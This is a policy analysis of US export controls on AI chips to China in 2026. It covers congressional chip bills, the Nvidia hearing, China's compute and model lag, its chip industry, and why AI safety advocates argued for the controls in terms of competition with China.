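The negotiators needed one last approval, from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. The committee oversees export controls, and leaders usually ask a committee's chair before putting its business into the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that Scott endorsed the measures on 3 December, having not publicly supported them before. Faisal, citing Bloomberg in part, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three.

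### The hearing of 3 December

Scott gave his approval shortly before he opened a hearing at which Huang, reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive, was the only witness. Two days earlier, House members had questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours. At the hearing, Scott told anyone looking for bipartisanship in a broken political environment, "This is it" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren said Americans wanted aggressive action on AI in general. She added that, whatever people thought about regulating AI, she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States.

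Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. He also had "great confidence" that Nvidia's customers did not send chips to China, and he did not believe that Megaspeed had done so, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

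These statements can all be true if the smuggling happens after Nvidia's direct customers have resold the chips. In that case, asking Nvidia to vet those customers more carefully would do little to stop it, and a mechanism that stays with the chip, as the Chip Security Act would require, would help more.

Warren asked whether anyone in the federal government had questioned Huang about chip smuggling, and he answered, "Not that I recall." His answer is surprising because the Commerce Department had opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024. Investigators may have questioned other people at Nvidia first, but the answer will make it harder for the administration to argue that Congress can leave enforcement to the agencies.

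Republicans were as harsh as Democrats. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members. Banks accused Huang of dismissing national security warnings, brought up the money spent against GAIN AI, and asked why Huang was "now" saying he was for the bill. Huang said he did not recall the comment, so the exchange does not establish that Nvidia has changed its position.

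The committee ended by authorising a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to appear on 17 December, though he said he would. Senators spent most of the nearly four hours on Nvidia's conduct and Huang's affair with a former head of Megaspeed, which left little time to examine what the three bills would do.

### Where the bills stood in early December

By 4 December, Congress had not published the final text of the defence bill, though Bloomberg reported that it could come within days. Both chambers would then have to pass the bill and the president sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years, so the bill itself was very likely to become law.

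It was less certain that all three chip measures would still be in it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Marketplace that the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing was as high as 65 percent. He spoke as news of Scott's endorsement was coming out, so his estimate may not have accounted for it. He expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chip exports. Details such as the 18-month ban, the servicing rules and the tracking deadlines could also change, and the White House could press for weaker versions until the text came out.

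## Have the controls held back Chinese AI?

The controls have made the best AI chips scarce and expensive in China, and the United States has seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China. But the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about three to nine months. The gap in models can be small despite the large gap in chips because a laboratory short of chips can rent them abroad, use them more efficiently or train on the output of American models.

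### Chips in China

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet Yam News. China had about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power. The average chip in China was therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere:

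(10 ÷ 18) ÷ (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.51

Epoch AI based its estimate on customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. The records omit chips that Chinese companies make and package in China, and they can list smuggled chips as exports to Malaysia, so 10 percent may be too low. But other estimates are similar. Dan Wang, in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (2026), puts the American advantage at about seven to one, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at nine to one.

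Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large AI data centres in July 2026, only three of them in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). All the centres in the count together had the computing power of about 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the world's total, which puts that total at about 44 million. If China has a tenth of it, China has roughly 4.4 million H100-equivalents.

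Prices are the clearest sign that Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that sellers in late November were asking up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the American price. Less than three weeks earlier, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) had put the black-market price at $2.8 million. These are asking prices, and part of the markup pays smugglers for their risk. But like the high prices for H200s, they suggest that buyers lack a good alternative.

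### Computing power that Chinese laboratories can use

Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, which a count of chips inside China leaves out. That computing power was also getting harder to obtain by November 2026. Downing reports that Nvidia was imposing a 51 percent non-Chinese quota on its overseas cloud partners, and BIS's rule on remote access followed ten days later.

The best evidence of how much rented chips matter concerns Moonshot AI, which usually releases a major Kimi model about every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Reuters the company expected this gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power. The forecast comes from unnamed sources and assumes a complete cutoff, which the November rule does not impose, but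 Moonshot knows its own training plans better than outside analysts do.

Chinese developers have also said publicly that they need more compute. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less general knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power, and that it planned to close the gap by training on a larger scale.

The shortage may also cause China to lose researchers. Wang writes that Chinese AI engineers move to American laboratories partly because they can use far more compute there.

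### How far behind are the models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes the score of each major open model and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Most leading Chinese models are open, so this works fairly well as a comparison between the countries. The lags on the day each model's weights came out were:

| Model | Developer's country | Weights released | Days behind |
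|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | mid-2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

On 3 December 2026, the top open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. The top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon can buy as many American chips as it can afford, yet its open model was about three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's. Access to chips is not enough to put a company near the frontier.

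By Raschka's measure, a model falls one day further behind each day until its developer releases a better one, which is why the Moonshot forecast matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 days behind on 4 November to 93 on 3 December. If Moonshot started each release cycle 64 days behind, it would be about eight months behind just before its next release on a six-month cycle, and about 14 months behind on a yearly one. China's overall lag would grow less, because other Chinese laboratories would release models in between.

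Kimi K3.1 Pro's rank also depends heavily on the test. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) notes that it scored 55 on one widely used index at its October launch. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58, while Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. But Kimi K3.1 Pro came 13th on Agent Arena, which uses signals from real users' sessions, such as complaints and failed commands, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome (2026). One possible reason is that developers tune models to well-known benchmarks. Egypt Independent mentions this habit among open-model developers in its coverage of the earlier Kimi K3.

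Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, more than Raschka's three. In April 2026 the researcher Kyle Chan told the House committee on China that the lead was "several months or more". Raschka notes that American laboratories may be further ahead with models they have not released, in which case all these estimates may be too low.

### Serving users

Training a model takes chips for a limited time, but running it for customers takes chips for as long as they use it. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting customer demand took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

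ITHome reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to 4 bits each. Just holding them in memory takes 15 H20s with 96 gigabytes each, or 10 H200s with 141 gigabytes each. Five B300s would be enough, but American companies cannot legally sell those to China. Moonshot still charges half as much per token for the model as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, by Willison's figures. The chip shortage has therefore not kept Moonshot from competing on price, though the low price does not show how many customers it can serve.

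AI use in China rose from 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 to more than 30 trillion in June 2025, according to the country's National Data Administration. Google alone was then processing tokens at about the same rate, 980 trillion a month. The comparison is crude because a token from a small model takes much less computing than one from a large model, but it suggests that a single American company was running AI on a scale similar to all of China.

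Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* argues that Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency and adoption than about building the most powerful model first. That may be partly a choice and partly a way of coping with the chip shortage, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) gives both reasons.

Open weights also let Chinese developers spread their models without supplying the chips. A bank in Brazil can run Moonshot's Kimi on American hardware in its own data centre, without using any of Moonshot's computing power. The controls therefore do little to limit how many people use Chinese models, though they can limit how many a Chinese company serves itself.

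### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics of the controls, including David Sacks, argue that they help Chinese chipmakers by giving them the customers that Nvidia loses. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said that tighter restrictions reduce China's access to advanced chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own.

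Cambricon's sales growth is consistent with a protected market and desperate customers. Its sales stayed at around 700 million yuan a year from 2021 to 2023, then reached 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 alone.

In manufacturing, by contrast, growth slowed at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Its annual sales rose from $3.1 billion in 2019 to $7.3 billion in 2022, or about 33 percent a year, and then to $9.3 billion in 2025, or about 9 percent a year. This doesn't establish that the controls slowed SMIC, because the pandemic had caused a worldwide chip boom that ended in 2022, and most of SMIC's chips have nothing to do with AI. The 2022 starting date is also arbitrary, since Washington had already cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. But these figures don't suggest that Chinese chipmaking as a whole sped up after October 2022.

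Beijing was also subsidising the industry long before the controls. The first phase of its main national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, the second raised 204 billion in 2019, and the third raised 344 billion in 2024, slightly more than the first two combined. The controls probably explain some of that increase, but China would have spent heavily without them.

China's ability to produce AI chips depends on manufacturing equipment. ASML has never been allowed to sell China its extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to use older machines and print some layers in several passes. This takes longer and causes more defects. China responded by stockpiling the equipment it could still buy. Its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from $28 billion in 2022 to $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI.

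Memory is another limit. Huawei's AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted in December 2024. In September 2025 Huawei announced the Ascend 950PR, a chip with memory Huawei designed itself and an announced bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes per second, a third of the H200's. At 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the chip would have a TPP of 8,000, about half the H200's and less than that of Huawei's existing 910C.

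Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. The 910C performs about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 12,500:

600,000 × 12,500 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 474,000 H100-equivalents

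Huawei's planned 910C output is close to the output implied by Khawam's figures for all Chinese factories, though Huawei may have made more or fewer chips than planned. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, starting from about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would grow by about 50 million in 2026. Huawei's planned output would be about 1 percent of that increase.

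A Chinese commentator, translated in Cowhig's *On US – PRC Chip Competition* (2026), argued in November that China was narrowing the relative gap in chips while the absolute gap widened. Both can happen at once. If one country goes from 1 to 3 while the other goes from 10 to 20, the ratio between them falls but the difference grows. The claim may hold for the quality of individual chips, but in total computing power, a company that doubles its output each year still falls further behind a world that more than triples its capacity.

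The controls on chips have given Chinese chipmakers customers and probably more state money, but the controls on equipment and memory have limited what they can make. Restricting only chips would be much more likely to build up Huawei. The controls could still end up accelerating China's chip industry over a decade if Chinese companies learn to make chipmaking equipment themselves, and the equipment they have stockpiled gives them time to try.

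### China without the controls

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how Chinese AI would have developed without them, which nobody can observe. A simple comparison with the United States exaggerates the effect because American companies also have more money. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. That is an average of about $163 billion for each American company and $18 billion a year for Alibaba, a ratio of about nine to one. The gap in computing power is about the same size, so spending alone could in principle explain it.

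Chan blames both the controls and limited capital for the shortage at Chinese laboratories. The two are hard to separate, because a company that cannot buy the best chips has less reason to raise money for them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. A hedge fund he co-founded pays for DeepSeek, so money may be more of a problem for other start-ups.

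Chip prices are good evidence that the controls make advanced chips scarcer in China. Some sellers ask five or six times what Americans pay. If Chinese companies were held back only by a lack of money, they would buy fewer chips but pay roughly the American price. Smuggling doesn't weaken this evidence, because the prices already reflect the chips smugglers bring in. Beijing's own limits on H200 imports probably add to demand for smuggled chips, but American rules are the reason the B300 can't be bought legally. How much of the nine-to-one gap is due to the controls is unknown.

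The effect on models is much less certain. American policy kept changing, and for much of the period Chinese companies could legally buy H800s or H20s, so their progress does not show what consistent controls would have done. Chinese developers have also become more efficient. The Chinese developer Z.AI says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size. The shortage of chips may have encouraged these efficiency gains. But when Chinese laboratories publish their methods, American laboratories can apply them to far more chips, so the gains do not necessarily close the gap.

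Copying American models narrows the gap more directly. In distillation, a developer trains a model on answers from a more capable one. CNAS (2026) argues that this spares Chinese companies' limited compute, because American data centres generate the answers. Once one Chinese developer has benefited, others can distil from its model. Egypt Independent reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, and that a Moonshot executive denied it. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts thought this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress.

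Analysts in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) said the model showed the limits of American chip controls. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* (2026), called it "a true frontier model" from a company with far fewer resources than its American rivals. The model does refute the idea that the controls would keep China far from the frontier. But a three-month lag could mean either that the controls had no effect on models or that China would have been level or ahead without them.

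Delays at particular companies are more informative, because they show how far a laboratory has fallen behind its own plans. Z.AI intended to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better American safeguards against distillation had delayed the model, and that the new limits on computing power could push its release into 2027. If that account is right, the safeguards slowed Z.AI before the November chip rule had time to do so.

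## Why did safety advocates argue for chip controls in terms of competition with China?

Many safety advocates sincerely feared a Chinese lead in AI, and they knew that competition with China was an argument that persuaded both parties in Congress. Some also wanted to keep advanced chips where governments could oversee them, regardless of which country led. People worried about the dangers of advanced AI had helped design the controls before October 2022, and China was already central to their case then. In 2025, safety advocates lost most of the other federal rules they had wanted, and the officials who shared their concerns left the White House.

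### Who worked on the first controls

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* traces the 2022 controls to papers that CSET scholars wrote in 2020. In February Tarun Chhabra and a co-author recommended that the United States and its allies agree on terms for exporting leading AI chips to China. In April Saif Khan argued for controls on chipmaking equipment. In August Ben Buchanan warned that the United States was running out of time to restrict China's access to computing power.

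All four went on to work in the Biden White House. The Wire China (2025) reports that Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and that Chhabra and Matheny told Alan Estevez, the new head of BIS, that spring that they were planning something big. BIS published the rules in October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, interviewer Sebastian Mallaby told Chris McGuire, who had worked on the policy at the State Department, that this showed "quite some foresight".

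BIS publicly gave only military and human rights reasons for the controls. Former officials told WIRED that some officials were privately thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI better than people at all intellectual work. Others worried about automated hacking, bioweapons or propaganda, or about China using a supercomputer to develop hypersonic missiles. Some feared that a powerful AI system could help build a better one, so a small lead would keep growing.

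Critics noticed the connection early. In Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), Jacob Davis wrote that "longtermists", who give great moral weight to the distant future, had been key players in Biden's decision. He went further in *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (Jacobin, 2024), writing that the controls gave every sign of being "carefully directed" by CSET. Republican Senator Ted Cruz made a similar complaint in 2024 letters to federal agencies, saying that outside AI fellows in government might be serving their funders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

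Davis was right about who had argued for the controls, and WIRED's interviews later supported much of his account. His claim that CSET directed the policy is harder to defend. The first Trump administration had already cut Huawei off from advanced chips and worked with the Dutch to restrict equipment sales, and neither step depended on a theory about AGI. Estevez, who had spent three decades at the Pentagon, thought military planners would want China to lag in AI whether or not a breakthrough was close. The Washington Examiner adds that ties to a think tank do not prove that it or its donors dictated anyone's opinions. The CSET group probably made the controls earlier and broader than they otherwise would have been, but the officials it worked with had other reasons to agree.

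The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* suggests that an early focus on preventing AI misuse by anyone shifted to China in 2021 and 2022. But the CSET papers were already about China in 2020, so the same people more likely held both concerns throughout. In a December 2024 interview carried by The Cipher Brief, Buchanan said "the same people" had written Biden's AI policies and that he thought those policies were consistent.

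Davis (2025) complained in *DeepSeek vs Deep State* that this network had survived the change of president. Khan, for example, had just been promoted at the Commerce Department. But by August 2025, people who had written the rules had to defend them from outside government. Khan was at the Institute for Progress, Buchanan was at Johns Hopkins University and Chhabra was leading national security policy at Anthropic. Matheny had left in 2022 to run the research organisation RAND.

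### An argument both parties already used

Safety advocates did not invent the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that at a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

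Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Anyone who wanted votes from both parties for chip controls had good reason to cite competition with China, whatever they thought of the argument.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence was constructed and promoted "almost entirely" by US-associated actors. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper behind the Transformer article, so the two findings are not independent. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so some of the sharpest criticism of the race story comes from people with the same funder as the organisations that helped spread it.

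Export law also favoured arguments about foreign threats. The Export Control Reform Act lets the government restrict exports to protect national security or advance foreign policy, so someone who wants BIS to control a chip has to explain what a foreign buyer might do with it. The risk that an American company might lose control of a model at home gives BIS no reason to refuse an export licence.

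### What safety advocates lost in 2025

On his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which had imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, as the law firm Linklaters notes. The reporting rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS later used for model weights. David Sacks defended the decision by saying that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 showed how competitive the race was, and that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies" without regard to whether China would do the same.

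The federal AI Safety Institute survived in a different form when the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), major developers have voluntary agreements with CAISI to test models before release, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These agreements preserved some of the work safety advocates valued, but developers could refuse to take part.

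State laws were the other main route to binding rules, and they came under pressure too. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The administration moved cautiously back towards testing in 2026. Trump was due to sign an order on advanced models on 21 May but cancelled the event. WDBO, an Orlando radio station, reports that he feared such a policy could weaken America's lead in AI. The order he signed on 2 June lets developers give the government access to advanced models for up to a month before release. Roll Call (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary. According to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks, who had left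 the White House, helped keep the reviews voluntary and got the testing period shortened to 30 days. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

### Were chip controls the only bipartisan option left?

Congress could still agree on other AI questions. The 99–1 vote on state laws was more lopsided than any vote on chips, and in 2025 Congress passed a law against sexual deepfakes with almost no opposition. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. But defending state laws or banning deepfakes gave the federal government no control over frontier AI.

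Proposals that would have done so had less success. In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory federal testing of advanced models, but Congress did not act on the proposal that year. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) notes that it would also write existing federal programmes into law.

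The draft would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By September, senators were negotiating a stronger draft. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. For someone worried about American laboratories, the power to block models would be more useful than any chip rule. But the Senate draft would override state laws too.

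Under both drafts, supporters of state regulation would therefore give up existing state laws in return for federal ones. The chip bills involve no such trade, and most of their costs fall on a few companies, above all Nvidia. These differences, along with fear of China, probably explain much of why the chip bills have made more progress.

In June 2026, the administration used another compulsory tool in export law to restrict Anthropic's newest models. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Commerce Department imposed the restrictions through a private letter, which covered access over a network or by foreign nationals inside the United States. CEPA, a Washington think tank, criticised how abruptly the government imposed and lifted them. The restrictions gave the government real power over frontier models without a vote in Congress.

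Other federal measures remained, but chip controls were the only lasting, compulsory rules on frontier AI that large majorities in both parties had voted to strengthen. That support was enough to attract safety advocates, even though the controls don't regulate training inside the United States.

### Fear of a Chinese lead

Dario Amodei is the clearest example of someone who believes the China argument. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, he published the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and would happen perhaps by 2026 or 2027. He argued that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting that many chips, so whether China had such AI at the same time as the United States and its allies would depend largely on those controls. He mainly feared that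 China would use it to achieve military dominance.

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* had described a wider strategy. A group of democracies would develop AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a stronger military alliance equipped with AI.

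Amodei has held this view under an administration whose leading AI adviser disagreed with him, and while Anthropic was buying chips from Nvidia, which is good evidence that he means it. But the view also suits Anthropic's commercial interest, and it is impossible to tell from his public statements how much each motivates him.

The same belief can lead people to oppose safety rules. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also says democratic countries must develop AGI before authoritarian ones. OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against particular regulations, including rules on copyrighted material.

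### Words chosen for Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, campaigned in 2025 for the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers first refusal on AI chips. In ARI's press release after the Senate passed the defence bill containing it, Carson said that in the Senate it was "a badge of honor to put the U.S. first" (MacKenzie, *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*). In an earlier release, he called AI chips the "jet engine" of the American AI industry (MacKenzie, *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*). Carson also promised economic growth and faster American research, but neither release mentions catastrophic risk.

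ARI also wrote to the Senate jointly with American Compass, a conservative group that wants policy to favour American industry. American Compass would have been an unlikely signatory to a letter about loss of control over AI.

This looks tactical, but the wording also suits the bill, which was about who gets to buy chips first. The releases show which arguments ARI made in public, but they are little evidence of why its staff supported the bill. The tactical motive has the least direct evidence of the three, because people rarely announce that they chose an argument for its effect.

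### Keeping computing power governable

Some supporters care less about who leads than about how many people can build dangerous AI. Sastry and colleagues reasoned this way, and they valued chips because governments can count and withhold them. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* makes a similar case to researchers who work on the policy. It responds to Zilan Qian, who had argued that calling the controls "AI safety" damages cooperation with Chinese researchers.

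One supporter of export controls argues that the risk of catastrophe rises as powerful AI spreads, and that the controls slow the spread. The supporter admits that this argument doesn't settle who should hold the chips. American researchers tend to assume the United States and its allies should, and then wonder why Chinese colleagues disagree. The supporter distinguishes people who want controls for safety from China hawks and protectionists, and claims a position somewhere between them.

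The author also suggests banning all chip sales to China while giving Chinese companies broad access to rented computing power, with monitoring for dangerous uses. Egan and Heim made a similar case for renting over selling. Renting suits people who mainly want oversight, because the chip stays in a friendly country's data centre even when a Chinese company uses it. But people who want the largest possible American lead would see renting as almost as bad as selling, because the customer can keep the trained model. BIS's November 2026 rule against large rentals fits the aim of extending that lead better than the aim of oversight.

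### What each group tells lawmakers and its own readers

Chhabra and Amodei, both of Anthropic, make similar cases for chip controls. Chhabra told WIRED that strong controls were essential for America's "national security and AI dominance", and he spoke of protecting American troops. In his essays, Amodei addresses a general audience and writes much more about how powerful AI might become.

Research institutes vary their framing with the subject. CNAS called smuggling a "national security priority" in the title of its 2025 report. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, which introduces work with CNAS researchers to IAPS readers, Burga described chip controls more neutrally, as part of a debate about how to "limit emerging risks".

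Many of these institutes share a funder. CNAS credits Open Philanthropy with supporting its report on global computing power, and thanks Lennart Heim and Erich Grunewald for comments on the drafts. The Institute for Security and Technology began a project on chip export controls in July 2025 with money from the same foundation. Several reports from this network are weaker evidence of wide agreement than reports from unconnected institutes would be, though these ties don't make their findings wrong.

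The argument about competition with China is less useful to campaigners for a pause in AI development, because a lasting pause would need China's consent. PauseAI, the best-known group, calls for an international treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has studied chip monitoring as a way to check that every country complies with such an agreement.

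Advocates also emphasize different details when writing for readers who fear AI catastrophe. On LessWrong, a forum with many such readers, Rehman complained that some deadlines in the Chip Security Act were "longer than my AI timelines", meaning that dangerous AI might arrive before those deadlines. Rehman modeled surprise visits on nuclear inspections.

Arguing in Washington for cooperation with China can draw political attacks. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international work on AI regulation in 2026, at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Opposing the controls can feel just as awkward within the safety community. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user alesziegler asked whether partially lifting the controls was really bad for humanity, having seen many respected people say so but thinking their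 arguments made no sense. The user also promised that they were not a paid agent of either country.

### The coalition in late 2026

China hawks are the largest group in Congress that wants tighter controls, and most of them would want the controls even if AI posed no risk of catastrophe. Tom Cotton wants to deny China an economic or military advantage. David Feith, a former Trump official at the Hudson Institute, calls computing power China's "principal chokepoint" and criticises the administration for letting policy and enforcement drift. After the Megaspeed scandal, *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) urged lawmakers to act, arguing that Washington could not claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

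For Democrats such as Elizabeth Warren, the issue also concerns a very powerful company and its dealings with the president. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) also raises a concern about AI weapons. Ukrainian investigators found Nvidia's small Jetson Orin computer in a new Russian cruise missile and in drones that killed three people in July. American law already bars such exports to Russia, and the computer is too weak to reach the thresholds for data-centre chips, so the example supports enforcing export law in general more than it supports the bills on China.

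Some supporters of chip controls stand to make money. Amazon and Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, as the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025, and both would have moved ahead of Chinese buyers in the queue for chips. The companies wanted more chips for themselves but did not necessarily want China to have fewer, and a trade association that represents them, the Information Technology Industry Council, has pushed back against tighter controls.

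Investors could also profit from the race story. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" was at stake in the race to AGI. He then started a hedge fund that invested in chips, energy and data centres. It grew to $45 billion before collapsing in July 2026, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026).

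Safety groups are therefore a small part of a coalition that agrees on keeping chips from China but not on what American laboratories should do with their own. Cotton and Feith want the United States to stay as far ahead as possible, while the pause campaigners want it to stop developing frontier AI. Many of the groups with positions in between want to restore some of the binding domestic rules that Trump revoked in 2025.

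## Does holding China back reduce the risk from advanced AI?

Chip controls probably reduce some of the risk, mainly by slowing the spread of powerful models and giving American developers some room to be careful. But American developers had used little of that room by December 2026, and the lead over China is too short for the slowdown Dario Amodei says he wants. The controls had not prevented talks with China on AI risks, though neither government had yet sought an agreement that would require it to give up much.

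The case for the controls as a safety measure makes five claims:

1. The controls keep the United States ahead of China in AI.
2. A lead gives the United States time to be careful.
3. American developers or the government will use that time to make AI safer.
4. The world is safer with fewer leading developers.
5. The controls don't prevent cooperation with China that would reduce the risk more.

Someone who thinks a lead is useless for safety can still support the controls as a way to reduce the number of developers. Supporting them for the sake of the lead makes sense only if the first three claims are all true.

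### A lead in what?

The controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, but their effect on Chinese models is less certain. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) said China meaningfully lagged only in computing power. If that is right, unrestricted access to chips would remove the main thing keeping China behind.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never shows how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, engineers, minerals and allies. China may be counting on those other strengths. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means staying a year or two behind in models but putting AI into factories, robots and drones sooner than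 the United States does.

Keeping the best chips from China does only a little to stop that strategy. The restriction matters much more if AI becomes able to improve itself with little human help, because a small lead in models could then grow into a very large one. Bauschard asks in reply why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories and armies.

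### Can the United States afford to be careful?

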